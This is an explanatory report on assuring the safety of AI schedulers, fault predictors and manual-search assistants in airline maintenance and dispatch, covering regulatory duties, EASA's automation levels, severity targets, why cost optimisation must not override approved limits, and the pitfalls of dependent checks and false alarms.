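# Safety assurance of AI in aircraft maintenance scheduling and flight-operations support

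## How maintenance and dispatch decisions are made, and where AI enters

Safety assurance in aviation means gathering evidence that an aircraft, organisation or piece of equipment is safe enough for its intended use, and presenting that evidence to someone with the authority to reject it. Regulators developed the practice for aircraft and for the airlines and workshops that maintain them. Airlines have since brought artificial intelligence (AI) into the office work behind each flight. Some of this software has learned patterns from past data, and some of it searches a very large number of possible plans for a good one. It helps staff plan maintenance, predict faults, compare routes and find the right page in a manual. Most of it runs on the ground, but it can still affect a flight because planners, mechanics, dispatchers and captains act on its output.

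All of these people help keep aircraft airworthy, which means that each aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe flight. Parts wear, fluids leak and structures crack, so an aircraft stays airworthy only through continual work. This section follows one aircraft for a week to show who decides what. The aircraft is an invented twin-engine airliner that flies about ten hours a day on short routes, but the duties described are real.

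### From the manufacturer's analysis to a signed release

Most of the scheduled work in any given week goes back to an analysis that the manufacturer led before the type entered service. The usual method is MSG-3, the third version of a procedure from the airline industry's Maintenance Steering Group. Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, set out how it works for aircraft systems. Analysts begin with the aircraft's failure conditions, meaning the effects on the aircraft and its occupants that one or more failures can cause. They then take two steps:

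1. They sort each possible failure by its effect. Would the crew notice it in the course of normal duty, or would it stay hidden? Would it threaten safety, disrupt the operation or merely cost money?
2. They pick, from a fixed menu, the maintenance tasks that would work against that failure, and set an interval for each.

The lightest tasks are lubrication and servicing. An operational or visual check is a pass-or-fail test of whether a hidden function, such as that of a standby pump, still works. An inspection or functional check looks for damage or measures performance against a limit, and ranges from a look at touching distance in ordinary light to ultrasonic testing. Restoration returns an item to a set standard at a fixed interval, and discard replaces it with a new one. If a failure is tolerable, as with a reading lamp, the analysts may choose no preventive task and let the item run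 until it fails.

An inspection is worth scheduling only if mechanics can reliably detect that an item is losing its resistance to failure, analysts can define a threshold for that loss, and enough time passes between the first detectable sign and failure. That time determines how often to inspect. If a crack takes 4,000 flight hours to grow from visible to dangerous, inspections every 5,000 hours may not catch it in time. Predictive software also relies on this period, looking for the first sign in sensor data.

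The results go into a Maintenance Review Board report, from which each airline builds its maintenance programme, the approved list of an aircraft's scheduled maintenance tasks and their intervals. The manufacturer also issues airworthiness limitations, which cover safety-critical items such as the fuel tank system and cap the structure's total flight hours or flights. An airline cannot extend these limits based on its own experience. Meissner and colleagues put maintenance at up to 20% of an airline's direct operating cost and note that most scheduled tasks lead to no repair. Much of the commercial interest in AI comes from these two facts.

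In Europe, a continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) turns the maintenance programme into dated work. This is the approved organisation that plans an aircraft's maintenance and keeps its airworthiness records, and for an airliner it is usually part of the airline. For example, a CAMO planner sees on Monday morning that an inspection is due in 35 flight hours. The aircraft flies ten hours a day, so it will reach that limit during Thursday's flying, and Wednesday night is the last chance to do the inspection. The aircraft will spend that night at an airport with no suitable staff, so the planner checks the hangar slot, the parts and the licences of the people on shift, then books the inspection for Tuesday night at the main base.

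On Tuesday night, mechanics from an approved maintenance organisation do the work. A licensed engineer whom the organisation has authorised as certifying staff then signs the release to service, which states that the mechanics did the work properly and the aircraft may fly. In the United States, the airline keeps primary responsibility for airworthiness, and an authorised mechanic signs an airworthiness release or a log entry to similar effect.

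By signing, the certifying engineer attests under the European rules that the organisation has properly carried out the maintenance ordered, and that he or she knows of nothing that endangers the flight. The engineer does not normally recalculate what the order should have contained. If the planner or the planning software leaves the inspection out, the aircraft will be overdue on Thursday even if every signature on Tuesday night is correct.

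### A defect before departure

Suppose the planner got it right. On Thursday morning the crew finds that one of the two air-conditioning packs, which supply the cabin with cooled air, does not work. The first document anyone opens is the minimum equipment list (MEL), the approved list of items that may be inoperative at departure, with the conditions and time limits for each. An airline writes its own MEL from a master list for the aircraft type, and may make it stricter but not looser. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States regulator, sorts items by the time allowed for repair, which is three calendar days for category B, ten for C and 120 for D, not counting the day of discovery. Each category A item has its own limit.

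Suppose the pack is in category C, and the list permits departure with one pack if the aircraft stays below a stated altitude. A mechanic confirms that the conditions hold, carries out any procedure attached to the item, and enters a deferral, which is a recorded decision, within approved limits, to fly with a known defect or do a task later. The planner must then have the pack repaired by Sunday of the following week. The dispatcher must replan the flight because a jet burns more fuel at a lower altitude.

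A dispatcher is a ground-based specialist who, in the United States, holds an FAA certificate. US rules for scheduled airlines require the captain and the dispatcher to sign a dispatch release, the document that authorises a flight, before it leaves. They are jointly responsible for preflight planning, any delay and the release itself. They may sign only if both believe the flight can operate safely, so either can stop it from leaving. After takeoff, the dispatcher monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if either of them judges that it cannot continue safely as planned.

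Unlike American rules, European rules do not make the dispatcher jointly legally responsible for the release. The airline must keep operational control of its flights and may employ dispatchers to prepare them, but the captain decides whether to accept the aircraft with its open MEL items and whether to begin the flight.

### Schedulers, predictors and assistants

AI tools now serve most of the people involved in maintenance and dispatch decisions, and they differ in what they produce. A scheduler assigns each piece of work a time and place, and often the staff to do it. A predictor estimates the condition of a part or its remaining life. A language-model assistant, which uses software trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, searches manuals, answers questions or drafts entries.

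IAG (2026), the parent group of Aer Lingus, announced on 28 May 2026 that the airline was rolling out a platform called AISmartPlan in its maintenance production planning. The software uses flight schedules, aircraft availability and staffing limits to draft a plan of which engineers work on which aircraft and when. Planners decide whether to keep that draft and can change it by dragging tasks on a screen. Lucas De Almeida Ramos Faria, the airline's maintenance production planning manager, said that work which used to take hours each day now takes minutes. He also reported far greater confidence in the outcome, but IAG's announcement gives no error rate that outsiders could use to assess this.

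Alaska Airlines (2026) described a similar division when it announced its use of Tailsight, a platform that takes account of labour, parts, flight schedules and the work each station can do. Its planners generate, compare and refine plans, and the airline spent nearly two years with the supplier on requirements and tests. AISmartPlan went from proof of concept to working product in three months. Neither duration is evidence of safety by itself, but the difference suggests that airlines vary widely in how they introduce such tools.

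IAG also has a scheduler for engine maintenance. According to Aviation Business News, it runs through millions of possible maintenance scenarios and recommends a schedule that fits the supply of spare parts. Aer Lingus was the first to use it, for its CFM56 engines. The scheduler takes an estimate of an engine's condition as an input and outputs a maintenance slot, so it is not a predictor, though people could easily mistake it for one.

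In its account of its AI work, Delta lists "optimizing the frequency and timing of maintenance tasks" among the operational uses. Planners routinely choose when to do a task within its approved interval. But if optimizing frequency means lengthening the interval for a task in the maintenance programme, it would require changing an approved document, which no scheduler can amend. Delta does not say whether it means this, so an assurer would have to ask.

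Dispatchers have similar tools. *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes software that evaluates weather, fuel, winds and traffic together and offers routing options for the dispatcher to choose from.

Predictors have been in service for longer. Alice Belcher, head of predictive engineering and innovation at Delta, told a trade conference in April 2026 that the airline's maintenance division, Delta TechOps, had used machine learning in its workflow for almost a decade, according to Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO* (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul). The airlines French Bee and Air Caraïbes recently chose FleetLife, a service from the French manufacturer Safran, to monitor the landing gear of their 13 Airbus A350s. Safran's specialists will watch the equipment and recommend maintenance,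 according to *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The software detects the signals that the specialists interpret, and the airline decides whether to act on their advice. Safran monitored more than 600,000 flights at ten airlines while it developed the service, but gave no figures for delays or downtime avoided.

A warning from a predictive model does not by itself ground an aircraft; someone must still decide whether to replace the part that night or keep flying. Suresh Narayanan, chief executive of the maintenance company Jets MRO, told NBAA, the American business-aviation association, that operators typically move from monitoring to action when a model gives a 70–80% probability of failure within a defined period. According to the NBAA article, a component can fall short of an operator's own reliability standard without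 making the aircraft unairworthy under the manufacturer's limits. The absence of a warning matters more for safety, and in that case the scheduled inspection remains due. Meissner and colleagues found that current predictive systems mostly cover non-critical equipment or add tasks to the existing schedule. An airline needs a separate approval, known as maintenance credit, to remove a scheduled task based on such a system.

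Language-model assistants are the most recent AI tools to arrive. Air France-KLM launched a company-wide platform for AI projects on 17 July 2025, according to AltexSoft's *Air France‑KLM and Accenture Launch Agentic “AI Factory” on Google Cloud*. Travolution, in *Accenture and Google Cloud partner with Air France-KLM*, reported that the group had developed tools that search internal documents and write an answer from what they find, for tasks such as diagnosing and repairing aircraft damage. The assistant selects the passages and writes the answer, but the engineer decides what the damage is and which repair applies, and must work from the approved maintenance data whatever the assistant produces.

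Delta also uses AI to help technicians search for information, and uses it for some drafting. Belcher described an agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) that finds the purchase order for a part, reads the relevant log pages and assembles a complete warranty claim, leaving specialists more time to negotiate. The underlying technology may be much the same as for drafting repair instructions, but an error in those could damage an aircraft, rather than just cost money.

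One way to limit that second kind of error is to let the assistant find instructions but not write or reword them. Jo, in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, describes a system that ranks likely tasks for the technician, who then opens the procedure in the existing certified viewer. A wrong ranking can still lead the technician to the wrong procedure, but the text of that procedure is genuine. Jo reports retrieval accuracy above 90% on 49,000 synthetic queries, though real queries from technicians may be harder. Technicians spend up to 30% of their working time searching manuals, so the demand for such tools is clear. The company webAI claims to have cut the search for documents during one engine change from 16 hours to 20 minutes, but Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes* notes that the operator is unnamed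 and that nobody has independently verified the result.

One product can also combine the three kinds. AISmartPlan includes an assistant that answers questions and generates reports, as Aviation Week noted in *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*. An assurer who classified the whole platform as a scheduler would miss the assistant.

### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it divides work with its user. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, and Meissner and colleagues give the finer sub-levels from the agency's earlier guidance. The placements in the last column are judgements based on the published descriptions, not classifications by EASA or the airlines.

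| Level | What the AI does | Uses described above |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no direct interaction with a user and no link to a decision | None |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's gathering of information or analysis (1A) or decision-making (1B); the person keeps full authority | 1A: manual search at Delta and Air France-KLM. 1B: the Aer Lingus and Alaska schedulers, landing-gear recommendations from FleetLife, route options for dispatchers |
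| 2: human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight; the person keeps full authority (2A) or part of it (2B) | None |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time; a person can override upon an alert (3A) or not at all (3B) | None |

A level applies to a function, as Meissner and colleagues point out, so one product can have several. The level also depends on how people use the software, so it can change even if the software doesn't. The Aer Lingus scheduler is at Level 1 because planners review and adapt its plans. If the airline sent plans straight to the hangar and planners stepped in only when something looked odd, the same software would be at Level 2. Such a change could happen in practice, since Nicolas Grondin, the founder of AISmartPlan, has said that his goal was always to "fully automate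 maintenance planning".

The person's actual authority is harder to establish than the table suggests. Ryan Kee, who runs maintenance strategy at the regional airline CommuteAir, worries about a tool that always gives the answer to staff who lack the knowledge to understand the reasons for it. EASA likewise warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A planner with full formal authority may exercise very little of it when accepting several hundred assignments in a few minutes.

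The levels also do not measure how much harm a system could do, so severity needs its own analysis. A Level 1 scheduler that drops an inspection of a flight-control part could do more harm than a Level 2 tool that allocates hangar parking bays without asking anyone.

### Approval of the organisation and approval of the aircraft

The regulator examines software installed in an aircraft before an airline relies on it. European aviation law separates the rules for designing an aircraft from the rules for keeping it airworthy. The code in an engine controller is part of the aircraft's design, so the manufacturer must show the regulator that it is acceptable before the regulator certifies the aircraft type. Later changes to the code need approval as design changes.

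The regulator approves the organisation that uses planning software, whether that is an airline, a CAMO or a maintenance organisation. It bases the approval on the organisation's staff, facilities, procedures and records, then audits whether the organisation works as its procedures describe. The software normally has no certificate of its own, and a supplier cannot give an airline an approval that settles whether the tool is fit for that airline's fleet and programme. The organisation uses the tool to help meet its own duties, so if the tool leaves out an inspection, the organisation has failed in its duty, even if a supplier wrote the code.

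The division has exceptions. Meissner and colleagues describe guidance for helicopter health monitoring under which the FAA and EASA consider the whole chain from the sensor to the maintenance action, including ground stations that run on ordinary commercial hardware and software. The approval of a system on the aircraft then also covers a program on an office computer, because people rely on the program's output to judge the aircraft's condition.

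EASA is also developing its own AI rules, which are still at the proposal stage. Its paper for the Asia-Pacific regulators indicates how it would treat tools used by approved organisations. A tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should have the tool qualified to a degree that matches the risk. For the Tuesday inspection, the need for qualification would depend on whether the planner worked out the 35 remaining hours from the programme and the aircraft's records or read them off the scheduler's screen.

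## Working out what a wrong output could cost

Under EASA's proposal, the evidence required for a tool depends on its risk, so an assurer must first work out how much harm a wrong output could do. This requires tracing how an output used in the office could affect the aircraft.

### Tracing an output to its effect

Take the invented airliner again. Suppose its maintenance programme includes a periodic test of a standby hydraulic pump, which runs only if the main pump fails. The crew never uses it on a normal flight, so it can stop working without anyone noticing. The planning tool misreads an old record, treats the test as already done and leaves it out of the plan. The assurer follows the omission through five steps:

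1. **Wrong output.** The plan shows no pump test for the next 1,000 flight hours.
2. **Missed check.** The planner reviews the plan, sees nothing overdue and issues it.
3. **Aircraft flies.** It passes the limit for the test, and every flight feels normal.
4. **Failure.** The standby pump has in fact seized. Some weeks later the main pump fails too.
5. **Consequence.** The crew loses that hydraulic system and must land with what the others can still move.

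The severity of the fifth step depends on the aircraft. If two other hydraulic systems remain, the crew may face only a heavier workload and a longer landing run. If nothing else can move the flight controls, everyone aboard could die. The assurer needs the manufacturer's safety analysis or an engineer who knows the hydraulic system to judge this, because knowledge of the planning tool isn't enough.

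Manufacturers trace effects this way in a functional hazard assessment. They list what each system is meant to do, ask what would follow if it stopped or did the wrong thing, and rate the effect. The FAA's guidance on the method, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), asks them to consider anything that would reduce or worsen the effect, such as bad weather or a long flight to the nearest airport. Manufacturers may count on the crew to notice a failure and respond, but they must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing. An assurer can treat the planner at step 2 the same way, tracing the chain once with the error caught and once with it missed.

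If a scheduler crashes, planners notice at once and go back to spreadsheets, which takes time. A plausible plan with one task missing is usually much more dangerous. The scheduler handles thousands of tasks on everything from reading lamps to flight controls, so its worst credible effect is that of missing the most critical one. An airline that wants to treat the tool as low-risk would have to keep it from handling critical tasks.

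### Severity classes and probability targets

Aircraft designers rate failure conditions on a five-step scale, and each step has a maximum allowed probability. The first three columns below follow FAA guidance, which uses the same terms as EASA's. The planning errors in the last column are illustrative.

| Class | Effect | Target per flight hour, on average | A planning error that might contribute |
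|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | A seat-screen repair lands on the wrong night |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | A late route change adds routine work |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | A missed standby-pump test, with other hydraulic systems still working |
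| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less | A generator stays out of use past its repair limit, and another fails |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A missed inspection lets a crack grow in primary structure |

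These targets govern systems and equipment installed on aircraft, so they are only an analogy for a planning tool on an office computer. The severity classes suit such a tool fairly well, because they describe what happens to the aircraft whatever the cause. The probabilities are a poor fit because they are stated per flight hour, while the tool produces plans and its errors reach the aircraft only through people.

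The figure of one in a billion also came from rough assumptions. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each one per billion hours.

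The resulting probability limit applies to a single failure condition. The FAA states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that actual fatal accident rates are within one to two orders of magnitude of one in a billion. The comparison is loose because accidents have many causes besides system failures.

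The targets also depend on maintenance. Manufacturers may assume in their calculations that mechanics carry out reasonable scheduled tasks correctly, so a tool that drops a task removes maintenance the design relied on. In an example from the FAA guidance, a hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 per million flight hours and can go undetected for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present by then is about 4 in 1,000. A second failure, which occurs at a rate of 1 per 10 million flight hours, would then be catastrophic. The chance of both on a 2.5-hour flight is about 1 in a billion.

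If a scheduler skips one check, the hidden failure has 2,000 hours to develop, and the combined chance doubles. If the task disappears from the plan permanently, the chance is ten times higher after 10,000 hours and still rising. A late task and a lost task are therefore different hazards, although both first appear as the same gap in the plan.

The FAA would reject the design in its example even if every check were done, because it separately limits the chance of such a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. Once the hidden failure is present, the FAA allows the second failure a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. That is 10,000 times the target for a catastrophe, and the check is meant to keep the aircraft from flying for long in that state. Manufacturers and airlines had already been doing many such checks as industry practice. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule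 that followed accidents and incidents involving system failures, requires manufacturers of newly certified types to list the necessary checks among the airworthiness limitations.

For a learned model on the aircraft itself, engineers can derive a permitted error rate from a severity class. Conventional airborne software gets an assurance level instead of a failure probability, but Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require both for machine learning. The paper's example is a system that recognises "no entry" signs at airports and warns the crew. Losing the warning is minor because pilots look for the signs anyway, so the target is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier analysis of possible causes allotted 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs the model misses. Allowing for two signs on an average four-hour flight halves this to 2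 in 10,000.

No comparable calculation is standard for a scheduler, but it is worth reasoning in the same order, first working out what an error could do to the aircraft and then setting the tolerable error rate accordingly. If a supplier offers "99.9% accuracy", the assurer still has to find out which tasks make up the other 0.1%.

### Why a saving cannot buy risk

A natural way to build a scheduler is to put a price on everything and let the software find the cheapest plan. Consider an illustrative case. Postponing a task saves $20,000, and an accident would cost $500 million. A scheduler that minimises expected cost postpones the task whenever

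added accident risk × $500 million < $20,000,

which is any added risk below 1 in 25,000.

If an airline postponed 5,000 tasks a year at that risk, it would save $100 million a year and expect one accident every five years, at an average cost of $100 million a year. The scheduler would rate this as equal to doing the work on time. If each postponement lasted 100 flight hours, the added risk would be 4 in 10 million per flight hour, or 400 times the design target for a catastrophic failure condition.

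Assigning a higher dollar value to an accident does not solve the problem. At $5 billion, the scheduler would still accept a risk of up to 1 in 250,000 to save $20,000. The airline keeps that saving, while passengers who know nothing of the decision bear most of the danger.

Nobody knows precisely how much risk it adds to postpone one task on one aircraft. The FAA warns that data on component failures are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates of the probability of failure conditions. This is true even of systems that their manufacturers have analysed for years. Optimisation makes such errors worse, because a scheduler that compares thousands of tasks will tend to postpone those with the lowest estimated risk, including many whose risk has been underestimated.

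Airlines therefore treat approved limits as constraints that no cost saving can justify breaching. The scheduler minimises the cost of the plan, *C*, subject to *hᵢ* ≤ *Lᵢ* for every task *i*, where *hᵢ* is the time flown since mechanics last did the task and *Lᵢ* is the approved limit. Limits set in flights or calendar days work the same way. The scheduler can choose the cheapest of Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday night for the inspection due in 35 flight hours. It can choose Thursday night only if the aircraft stays on the ground until the work is done.

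Some optimisation methods handle a limit by adding a large penalty to the cost of any plan that breaks it. Suppose the penalty for an overdue task is $50,000 and the only compliant plan means cancelling a flight at a cost of $80,000. The software will choose the plan with the overdue task because it costs less. Its plans may show no overdue tasks for months, until a week with too few hangar slots. An assurer should ask the supplier how the software handles limits, then test it with a case that no normal plan can satisfy. The software should either ground an aircraft or report that no plan exists.

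For certain mandatory checks, the FAA guidance allows small adjustments to the interval and exceptional short-term extensions, because the calculations behind the interval are uncertain. An extension has to go through an approved procedure, so the scheduler can show a planner that one would be useful but should keep to the existing limit until somebody with the authority grants it.

### How regulators weigh cost

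A good objection to all this is that limits already reflect a trade-off between safety and money. A regulator could nearly always make flying a little safer by making it more expensive, so by stopping somewhere it has put a price on safety. On this view, a scheduler should be free to do the same openly.

Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) shows that this can lead an agency to reject a safety requirement. The FAA had set new limits on pilots' working hours to reduce fatigue, but had left out crews who fly only cargo. It estimated that covering them would cost about $452 million and bring benefits of about $3 million, or $10 million on its most favourable assumptions. It declined to make the limits compulsory for cargo airlines, which may adopt them voluntarily.

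Pilots' unions objected that Congress had told the FAA to base the rule on the best available science about fatigue and had never mentioned cost. The FAA replied that the same law let it consider any other matter it thought appropriate. Part of the gap between cost and benefit presumably reflects how few people a cargo aircraft carries. But cargo pilots get just as tired as other pilots, and the unions had reason to dislike a calculation that gave their fatigue so little weight.

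Such estimates are also sensitive to their assumptions. When the FAA first proposed the working-hours rule, it estimated the cost at $1.25 billion over ten years, or $804 million in present value. Preventing one accident to a 150-seat airliner in the near future would have more than covered the present-value cost. Without assuming such an accident, the agency would have had to value each life saved at $12.6 million, more than it did, for the benefits to match the costs.

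Regulators do trade safety against money, so the case for fixed limits has to rest on how they do it. The FAA published its figures, invited comments and had to defend its decision in court. While preparing that defence, it found errors in its first analysis of the cargo costs and had outside specialists redo the work. A scheduler that traded risk for money overnight would set its own value on the risk to one aircraft, using numbers that nobody outside the airline could see. An airline that thinks a limit is too strict can present its evidence to the regulator and ask for a change.

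### Barriers that fail together

Between a wrong output and an accident there are usually several barriers, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Here is an illustrative version. A tool gives a wrong due date once in 1,000 outputs, the planner's check misses 1 in 100 of those errors, and an error that gets through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million per output.

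At a million outputs a year, that is one harmful event per century. But the multiplication is valid only if the check misses errors for reasons unrelated to those that made the tool wrong. Suppose the tool went wrong because the maintenance database gave the wrong date for the last inspection, and the planner checks the plan against the same database. The two dates agree, and the check misses the error every time:

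1/1,000 × 1 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million per output.

Harm now occurs once a year. The planner checks as carefully as before and signs the same form, but the check no longer reduces the risk.

If the faulty shared database causes only a tenth of the tool's errors, the planner misses all of those and 1 in 100 of the rest, or about 11% overall. The chance of harm is then about 1 in 9 million, eleven times higher than in the first calculation. Training planners to miss only 1 in 1,000 of the other errors would barely reduce that chance. Checking the inspection dates against a second source, such as the signed work records, would help far more.

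In aircraft design, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By analogy, a wrong plan and a check that misses the error are one failure if both rely on the same data, and the airline should not count that check as a separate barrier. An independent check does not share the data, software or reasoning that produced the output. Running the tool a second time is not an independent check. As Pai points out, a trained model that no longer learns gives the same response to the same input, so it will repeat any error.

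It is harder to give a check independent reasoning than to give it separate data. A planner who sees the tool's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. Two tools from different suppliers may have learned the same mistakes from the same historical records.

A plan can also expose redundant systems to the same error. The FAA lists maintenance errors among the things that can disable several redundant systems at once. Scheduling the same job on both engines in one night shift is efficient because the mechanic already has the tools out, but a mechanic who has misunderstood how to fit a seal will then introduce the same fault in both engines. A scheduler that checks only due dates will not flag the plan, because every task is on time.

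The barrier calculation is better for comparing arrangements than for proving that one is safe. Its least certain number is usually the human error rate. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight-crew errors, and there is little reason to think planners' errors would be easier to quantify. The tool's error rate is an average over the cases tested, so an airline with older aircraft and less complete records may see a higher rate. A missed inspection may also matter most on those aircraft.

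### The cost of caution

Doing more maintenance, or doing it sooner, can guard against the danger of missed work, but the extra work has drawbacks, some of which are safety risks.

The most obvious effect of a wrong output is wasted money and time. Meissner and colleagues identify scheduled work as a significant driver of direct maintenance cost and a regular source of downtime, although most of it already leads to no repair. If a scheduler cautiously sets a 4,000-hour task for every 3,000 hours, the task is done a third more often. The extra visits take up hangar slots and licensed engineers that other aircraft may need, and could push another aircraft's inspection closer to its limit.

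The problem with failure predictors is false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when failures are rare. Suppose a model monitors 10,000 parts, of which 10 are about to fail. It catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the healthy parts, or about 200. Only about 4% of its alarms (9 of 209) are genuine. If each removal costs $8,000, the airline spends about $1.67 million to prevent nine failures, so acting on every alarm saves money only if the average failure would have cost more than about $186,000.

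More generally, removing a part is worth the cost when the probability of failure exceeds the cost of removal divided by the cost of failure. By this simple calculation, waiting until a failure is 75% likely, which is within the 70–80% threshold that Suresh Narayanan described, makes sense only if the failure would cost about a third more than the removal, or if there is time to gather more evidence first. Waiting that long may suit a part whose failure causes a short delay. Where a failure could endanger the flight, the airline must follow the approved limits regardless of either threshold.

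False alarms can also cause physical harm. To replace a healthy pump, a mechanic opens a working system, disconnects pipes and reassembles it. If one removal in 100 introduced a new defect (another illustrative figure), the 200 needless removals would add two defects to aircraft that had nothing wrong with them. The assurer should trace "remove this pump" through the same five steps as a missed test, with the reassembly error in place of the undetected failure. If the alarm comes just before departure and no spare is available, the airline may also have to cancel the flight.

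An alert can itself do harm. The FAA allows designers of cockpit warnings to suppress some alerts during takeoff and other critical phases, when distracting the crew would be more hazardous than leaving it unaware for a while. In maintenance planning, false alarms do harm more gradually. A planner who has investigated 200 alarms about healthy parts may give the next one less attention, and the 1 in 100 miss rate assumed for the planner's check would then no longer hold.

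## Setting the level of assurance, and what it adds to ordinary software quality practice

After assessing what harm a wrong output could cause, an assurer decides how much evidence to require before staff may rely on the tool. Under the test EASA proposed in September 2026, this depends on whether someone fully and independently verifies the output. If nobody does, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk, meaning there should be evidence that people can rely on it without fully checking its output by other means.

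### Three tools under EASA's test

A planner reading a draft plan can judge whether Tuesday night is a sensible time for an inspection, but can't see an inspection that the scheduler has left out. Fully verifying the plan requires comparing it with the whole maintenance programme. For example, a fleet of 40 aircraft with 3,000 scheduled tasks each would have 120,000 due dates, too many for a planner to check by hand every day.

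The airline could instead write a small separate program that recalculates every due date from the approved maintenance programme and the signed work records, and blocks any plan with a late or missing task. The scheduler may then need no qualification for due dates. The checking program would need qualification because staff would rely on it, but it contains only ordinary arithmetic, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a search through millions of plans. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for aircraft systems, in which safety monitors built by traditional methods keep the whole system's behaviour within bounds. A due-date checker would not detect that the scheduler had assigned an engineer without the right licence, so that error needs a separate check.

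The level of assurance a fault predictor needs depends on whether the airline keeps the scheduled inspection. Suppose a model monitors the main hydraulic pumps on the invented airliner and warns when one is likely to fail soon. If the airline keeps every inspection and uses warnings only as a reason for extra checks, a missed warning doesn't remove any protection the maintenance programme relied on. A mechanic who tests the pump before removing it will also catch many of the false alarms. The model then needs little or no qualification. If the airline drops the inspection because the model is monitoring the pump, it relies on the absence of a warning and needs approval for maintenance credit.

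Informal reliance is harder to spot. Suppose a crew reports an odd noise, and the engineer puts off investigating because the model rates the pump as healthy. Nobody has changed the maintenance programme, but the engineer has based a safety decision on an unverified output.

Technicians using a manual-search assistant can verify the procedure they open. In the retrieval system that Jo describes, technicians see the genuine text in the certified viewer and can confirm that it applies to the aircraft they are working on. If similar procedures exist for two versions of a pump and the assistant lists only one, the technician has to compare part numbers to discover the mistake.

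An assistant that writes its own answers needs more caution. If it gives a bolt torque and the mechanic uses that figure without opening the manual, an error could leave the bolt loose. The airline can require mechanics to take figures only from the approved manual, but it then has to find out whether they follow the rule on a busy night shift. Manufacturers are entering this field too. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) names documentation as an early application. The same test would apply to a manufacturer's assistant.

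If a tool does need qualification, the assurer sets its assurance level, which is how rigorously it must be developed and checked, according to how severe the effects of a failure could be. EASA's September paper contains no scale of levels for tools. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows work on AI-based tools as separate from the rulemaking, within a programme that runs from 2024 to 2027. Until EASA publishes criteria, an airline has to propose a level and defend it to its auditors.

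### What binds an airline today

Airlines already have legal duties that cover these tools as they would any other software. European rules make a CAMO responsible for getting maintenance done on time and require it to identify the hazards in its activities and manage the risks. US rules require an airline to apply safety risk management when it introduces a new system or revises an existing one. Since February 2026, European information-security rules have also required these organisations to manage threats to systems that could affect flight safety. An auditor can therefore ask for the risk assessment behind a new scheduler, but has no AI-specific aviation rule to cite when asking how the supplier chose its training data.

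The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but much of its effect on aviation is indirect. Under Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law, the Commission must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It is unclear whether an office scheduler counts as a safety component. The EU's Omnibus law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes little immediate difference to a maintenance planner, because EASA has not yet turned those requirements into maintenance rules.

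EASA's main step in that direction is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of draft rules that it published for comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the NPA as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the Act. It covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

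According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary on the drone-regulation website 120magl, the draft grades hazards from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact) and derives assurance levels from them. The draft also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools that no person independently checks. If the summary is right, a scheduler that handles inspections of primary structure might fall outside the framework unless a separate check limited the harm it could do. An airline also could not use the framework to justify having one AI model approve another's plans without a human check.

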